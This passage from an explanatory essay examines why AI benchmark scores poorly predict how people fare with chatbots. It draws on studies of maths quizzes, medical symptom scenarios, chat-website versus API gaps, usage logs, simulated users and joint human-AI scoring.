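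In 69% of the failed conversations, the person's first real prompt did not closely copy the question. Chang and colleagues treat this as further evidence that phrasing caused the errors. It is weaker evidence than the missing answers, because rephrasing may have been just as common in successful conversations.

People could also improve on a weak AI. The researchers picked out conversations in which the user correctly answered a question that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of them (49% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama), the model gave the user the correct answer, so the user's wording or follow-up questions may have helped. In the others, the user reached the right answer without getting it from the AI. Some of these users probably guessed, since there were only four options.

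People using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. People using Llama were less accurate than Llama alone on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Accuracy fell more with GPT-4o, the stronger model, than with Llama, so the gap between the models was smaller when people used them.

Only 34% of conversations followed the path that a benchmark assumes, where the person enters the question almost word for word, the AI answers and the person submits its answer. That figure would have been higher if the study had let people copy and paste the question. Chang and colleagues blocked pasting partly because people with a question of their own usually have no written version to copy. This makes sense for someone asking about a headache, but a student with an online worksheet could paste in the whole problem, and their results might be closer to the free-text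 score.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

People who ask an AI for medical advice do have to describe the problem themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

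When the researchers gave the AIs the full scenarios directly, the AIs named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same AIs named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

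| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop comes from the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that in 16 of them the person began with only part of the necessary information. In only seven of those 16 did the person add more symptoms later. The AIs' advice also changed with small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, and the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

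The second drop comes from how people choose among the AIs' suggestions. The AIs mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. In comparison, 38.7% of the conditions on participants' final lists were relevant, so participants did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

More of the loss came after the AI had named the right condition than before it had. In the failed ChatBench conversations, by contrast, GPT-4o usually hadn't given the right answer. The type of task may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question shows people the possible answers and a maths answer is often easy to check, but most people can't tell which of two plausible illnesses fits their symptoms better.

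The measure may overstate the difference between the AIs and the participants, because listing more conditions gives more chances to include a relevant one. Participants listed only 1.33 on average, and an AI answering alone may have listed more. The participants were also playing a role. A real patient knows more about their headache than a written scenario can convey and has a much stronger reason to describe it well, but may also be frightened or in pain. All three AIs date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit.

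The researchers also tested whether a standard benchmark could have predicted these results. They scored the AIs on 236 medical-exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions as the scenarios. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the AIs. In several cases, an AI scored above 80% on the matching exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But an exam question supplies the relevant symptoms, and judging by the transcripts, getting those symptoms from the patient seems to have been a large part of the difficulty.

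### What is lost without any user

Some of the difference between a benchmark score and everyday performance comes from the interface rather than the users. Researchers usually test a model through an API, a direct connection for software developers, while most people use a chat website, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other settings. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026.

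Accuracy was 3.4 points lower on average through the websites than through the API, and answers were slightly less consistent when the researchers repeated a question. The differences varied widely, and the largest for GPT 5.4 Thinking was 19 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API but slightly lower on the website.

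Rankings carried over well only when the systems' scores were far apart. On MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.11. On a harder test of factual knowledge, with scores from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. A lead of one or two points on a leaderboard is therefore little reason to prefer one chatbot to another, but a lead of 30 points probably is a good reason.

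Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding published versions of the hidden instructions to the API prompts. The average gap, counting differences in either direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They couldn't confirm that each website used the same version of the model as the API, so some of the gap may come from comparing different models.

The format of a test can also affect results when no person takes part. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six leading models the same medical cases in several formats. On four clear emergencies, the share of responses that failed to recommend going to the emergency department immediately ranged from 16.7% to 50.0% across formats. These rates are imprecise because they come from only four cases, but they show that a more natural prompt can change the result even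 when a researcher writes it.

ChatBench and the medical study help isolate the effect of users because participants talked to the models in the researchers' own chat windows, not on the companies' websites.

| Change from the benchmark | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A company's website replaces the API | Seven chatbot systems, 2026 | 3.4 points lower on average |
| The person describes the problem | Medical scenarios, 2024 models | About 95% falls to 69% |
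| The person chooses the final answer | Medical scenarios, 2024 models | 69% falls to under 35% |

These losses come from different tasks and models, so they can't be added up. But the losses through users in the medical study are so much larger that fixing the websites alone would probably not have solved the problem for its participants. An AI that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might help more.

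### The case for static tests

Static tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and every AI gets the same questions. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that benchmarks are a poor guide to behaviour in long conversations, but credit them with making it possible to compare systems and track progress. A developer can rerun a static test after every change to a model. By contrast, Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published 16 months later, when many users had moved on to newer models. Nobody can repeat that study under the same conditions with the same people, because they have since seen the scenarios and had more practice with chatbots.

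Better static tests also predict people's results with an AI more accurately. In ChatBench, letting the AI answer in its own words halved the average prediction error without adding human participants. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) uses 240 tasks to test teamwork, such as checking a weaker model's work or refusing an unsafe shortcut. It scores each model only on tasks the model can solve alone when it has all the information, so a low score reflects poor teamwork rather than missing knowledge. Such a test could identify AIs that are bad at asking for information or correcting a partner. Researchers would still need to compare the scores with human partners' results to show that people do better with higher-scoring AIs.

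A static test with realistic inputs is close to the right measure for an AI that works without a person. For example, a system that automatically sorts invoices never has to persuade anyone or interpret a vague question. A static test is also largely suitable when someone delegates a well-defined task and uses the result unchanged, if the test resembles the task.

Studies of people using AI also need to measure how well the AI does alone. Without the AIs' solo score of 94.9%, Bean and colleagues couldn't have told whether participants did badly because the AIs lacked medical knowledge or because participants' final answers didn't reflect it.

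### Trials, competitions and conversation logs

Each way of testing an AI with people gives up something that a static benchmark offers. This is a rough comparison:

| Method | Cost | Time to test a new AI | Whose behaviour it measures | Are the right answers known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | Very low | Hours | The AI's only | Yes |
| Trial with users | Thousands of pounds or more | Weeks to months | Recruited people | Usually |
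| Live competition | Moderate to high | Months | Motivated players | Yes |
| Conversation logs | Low for the company that holds them | Weeks after release | Ordinary users | Rarely |
| Simulated users | Low | Hours to days | Another AI's | Usually |

Researchers can run trials without spending much on ordinary participants. The 1,298 people in the medical study received £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, and ChatBench's main study paid its 650 workers at most about $4,100. Both figures leave out the researchers' time, which probably cost much more, and a trial with doctors or lawyers would be far more expensive. Trials are the best way to find out whether an AI helps, because they can assign people at random to different AIs or to none. But paid strangers answering set questions may not behave like people with problems of their own.

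Live competitions such as Gor and colleagues' quiz tournament have skilled players and real consequences, but they involve few people and are hard to rerun for each new model.

Logs record what people do when nobody has given them a task. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from the Claude website, using data that Anthropic collected in April and May 2026 and grouped to protect privacy. Most users gave vague, high-level instructions and asked for everything at once, so imprecise prompting isn't limited to paid participants. About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and in 79% of those the user tried to fix it.

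People also seemed to take more care when the stakes were higher. They used the AI's output unchanged in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones, and the high-stakes conversations were almost twice as long. But important tasks may be more complicated, and someone who heavily edits an answer could be making it worse. Since the logs don't record whether the AI was right, they can't show whether people relied on it appropriately. They also end when the user leaves, so they leave out anything the user checked or changed afterwards.

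An AI also did the labelling. Shao and colleagues compared its labels with their own on ten conversations for each feature, and at first the labels matched only 56% of the time. They then revised the AI's instructions until every label in the sample matched. Because they used those same conversations to revise the instructions, the match doesn't show how accurate the labels are on a quarter of a million others, and small differences between groups could be due to labelling errors.

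### Simulated users

A simulated user is an AI that plays a person talking to the AI under test. If it behaved like a real user, testing could be as fast as a static benchmark and as realistic as a conversation. Chang and colleagues built one by training GPT-4o further on real ChatBench conversations covering 60% of the questions. They then tested how well it predicted people's accuracy on the rest.

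| Method of prediction | Correlation with accuracy of GPT-4o's users | Correlation with accuracy of Llama's users |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| AI alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before extra training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after extra training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The extra training raised the simulator's correlation with people's accuracy by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. Before that training, the simulated user made too few human mistakes and predicted people's accuracy less well than the free-text test, which just asks the AI the question. That test is therefore the fairer baseline, and the trained simulator beat it by 14 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama. The gain is useful for GPT-4o but small for Llama, and it required thousands of real conversations. The researchers tested the simulator on new questions, but with the same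 two AIs and the same subjects, so the results don't show whether it works for a model nobody has tried yet, which is where a developer would most want to use it.

Simulated users also tend to be too easy to help. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a customer-service benchmark in which an AI agent deals with simulated customers of a shop or an airline. They had 451 people play the customers instead and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The people wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, against 1% for a simulator based on GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to give more details upfront and complain less when things went wrong.

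More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. In a small test, telling the simulator to behave more like the real customers brought some of its habits closer to theirs but lowered its overall resemblance score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Some groups of people are harder to simulate than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated customers might not notice that the chatbot served these groups badly.

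The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 real conversations about maths tutoring and document writing. When the researchers gave simulators a profile of each user's background and writing style, the simulators' ratings of AI assistants correlated at about 0.7 with people's own. This supports using simulators to compare how much people will like different assistants, which is a different task from predicting whether someone will believe a wrong answer.

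Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared users simulated by language models with 50 people from an earlier study. Those people had read the beginning of an AI's answer and chosen whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. On college mathematics, they relied on it 90% of the time when it sounded sure and 15% when it sounded unsure. The corresponding rates were 95% and 83% for a simulated user based on Phi 3.5, and 5% and 0% for one based on a version of Qwen. Even the most accurate model, tested with a different prompt, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. These were fairly small, freely available models, so larger ones might do better.

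Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were also a poor guide to how real people did. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores didn't predict which scenarios people would find hard to diagnose. So far, simulated users seem least dependable when the result depends on whether people recognise good advice.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems with simulated users, then having real people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This would keep most of the savings from simulating users. The human test should include a few systems that scored badly with simulated users, because otherwise nobody would find out if real people found them useful.

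### Scoring the person and the AI together

Other researchers propose scoring AIs mainly on what a person and an AI achieve together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for measuring complementarity, along with how the person and the AI interact. *UpBench* (2025) describes a similar proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson, who call such tests "centaur evaluations". Developers competing on a joint score would have a reason to build AIs that ask for missing facts and present answers people can check, which don't raise an AI's score when it is tested alone.

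The choice of tasks can decide the result, though. *CentaurEval* (2025) uses programming tasks that the best AI agents can't finish without human guidance and that people would do inefficiently alone. This is a good way to compare AIs as partners, because neither the person nor the AI can do the tasks well alone. But because the designers chose tasks that need both, success on them doesn't show that people improve the AI's work on ordinary programming tasks. The designers would also have to replace tasks as agents learned to finish them unaided.

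A joint score also depends on who takes part. ChatBench's participants got 28–40% of the college mathematics questions right alone. Mathematics students would have scored much higher alone and probably caught more of the AI's errors. To compare two AIs fairly, researchers need to assign them at random to people from the same group. One session may not be enough for the comparison either. Lee and colleagues' participants changed how they wrote prompts during a ten-question quiz, so the AI that helps beginners most may not be the one that helps them most after a month.
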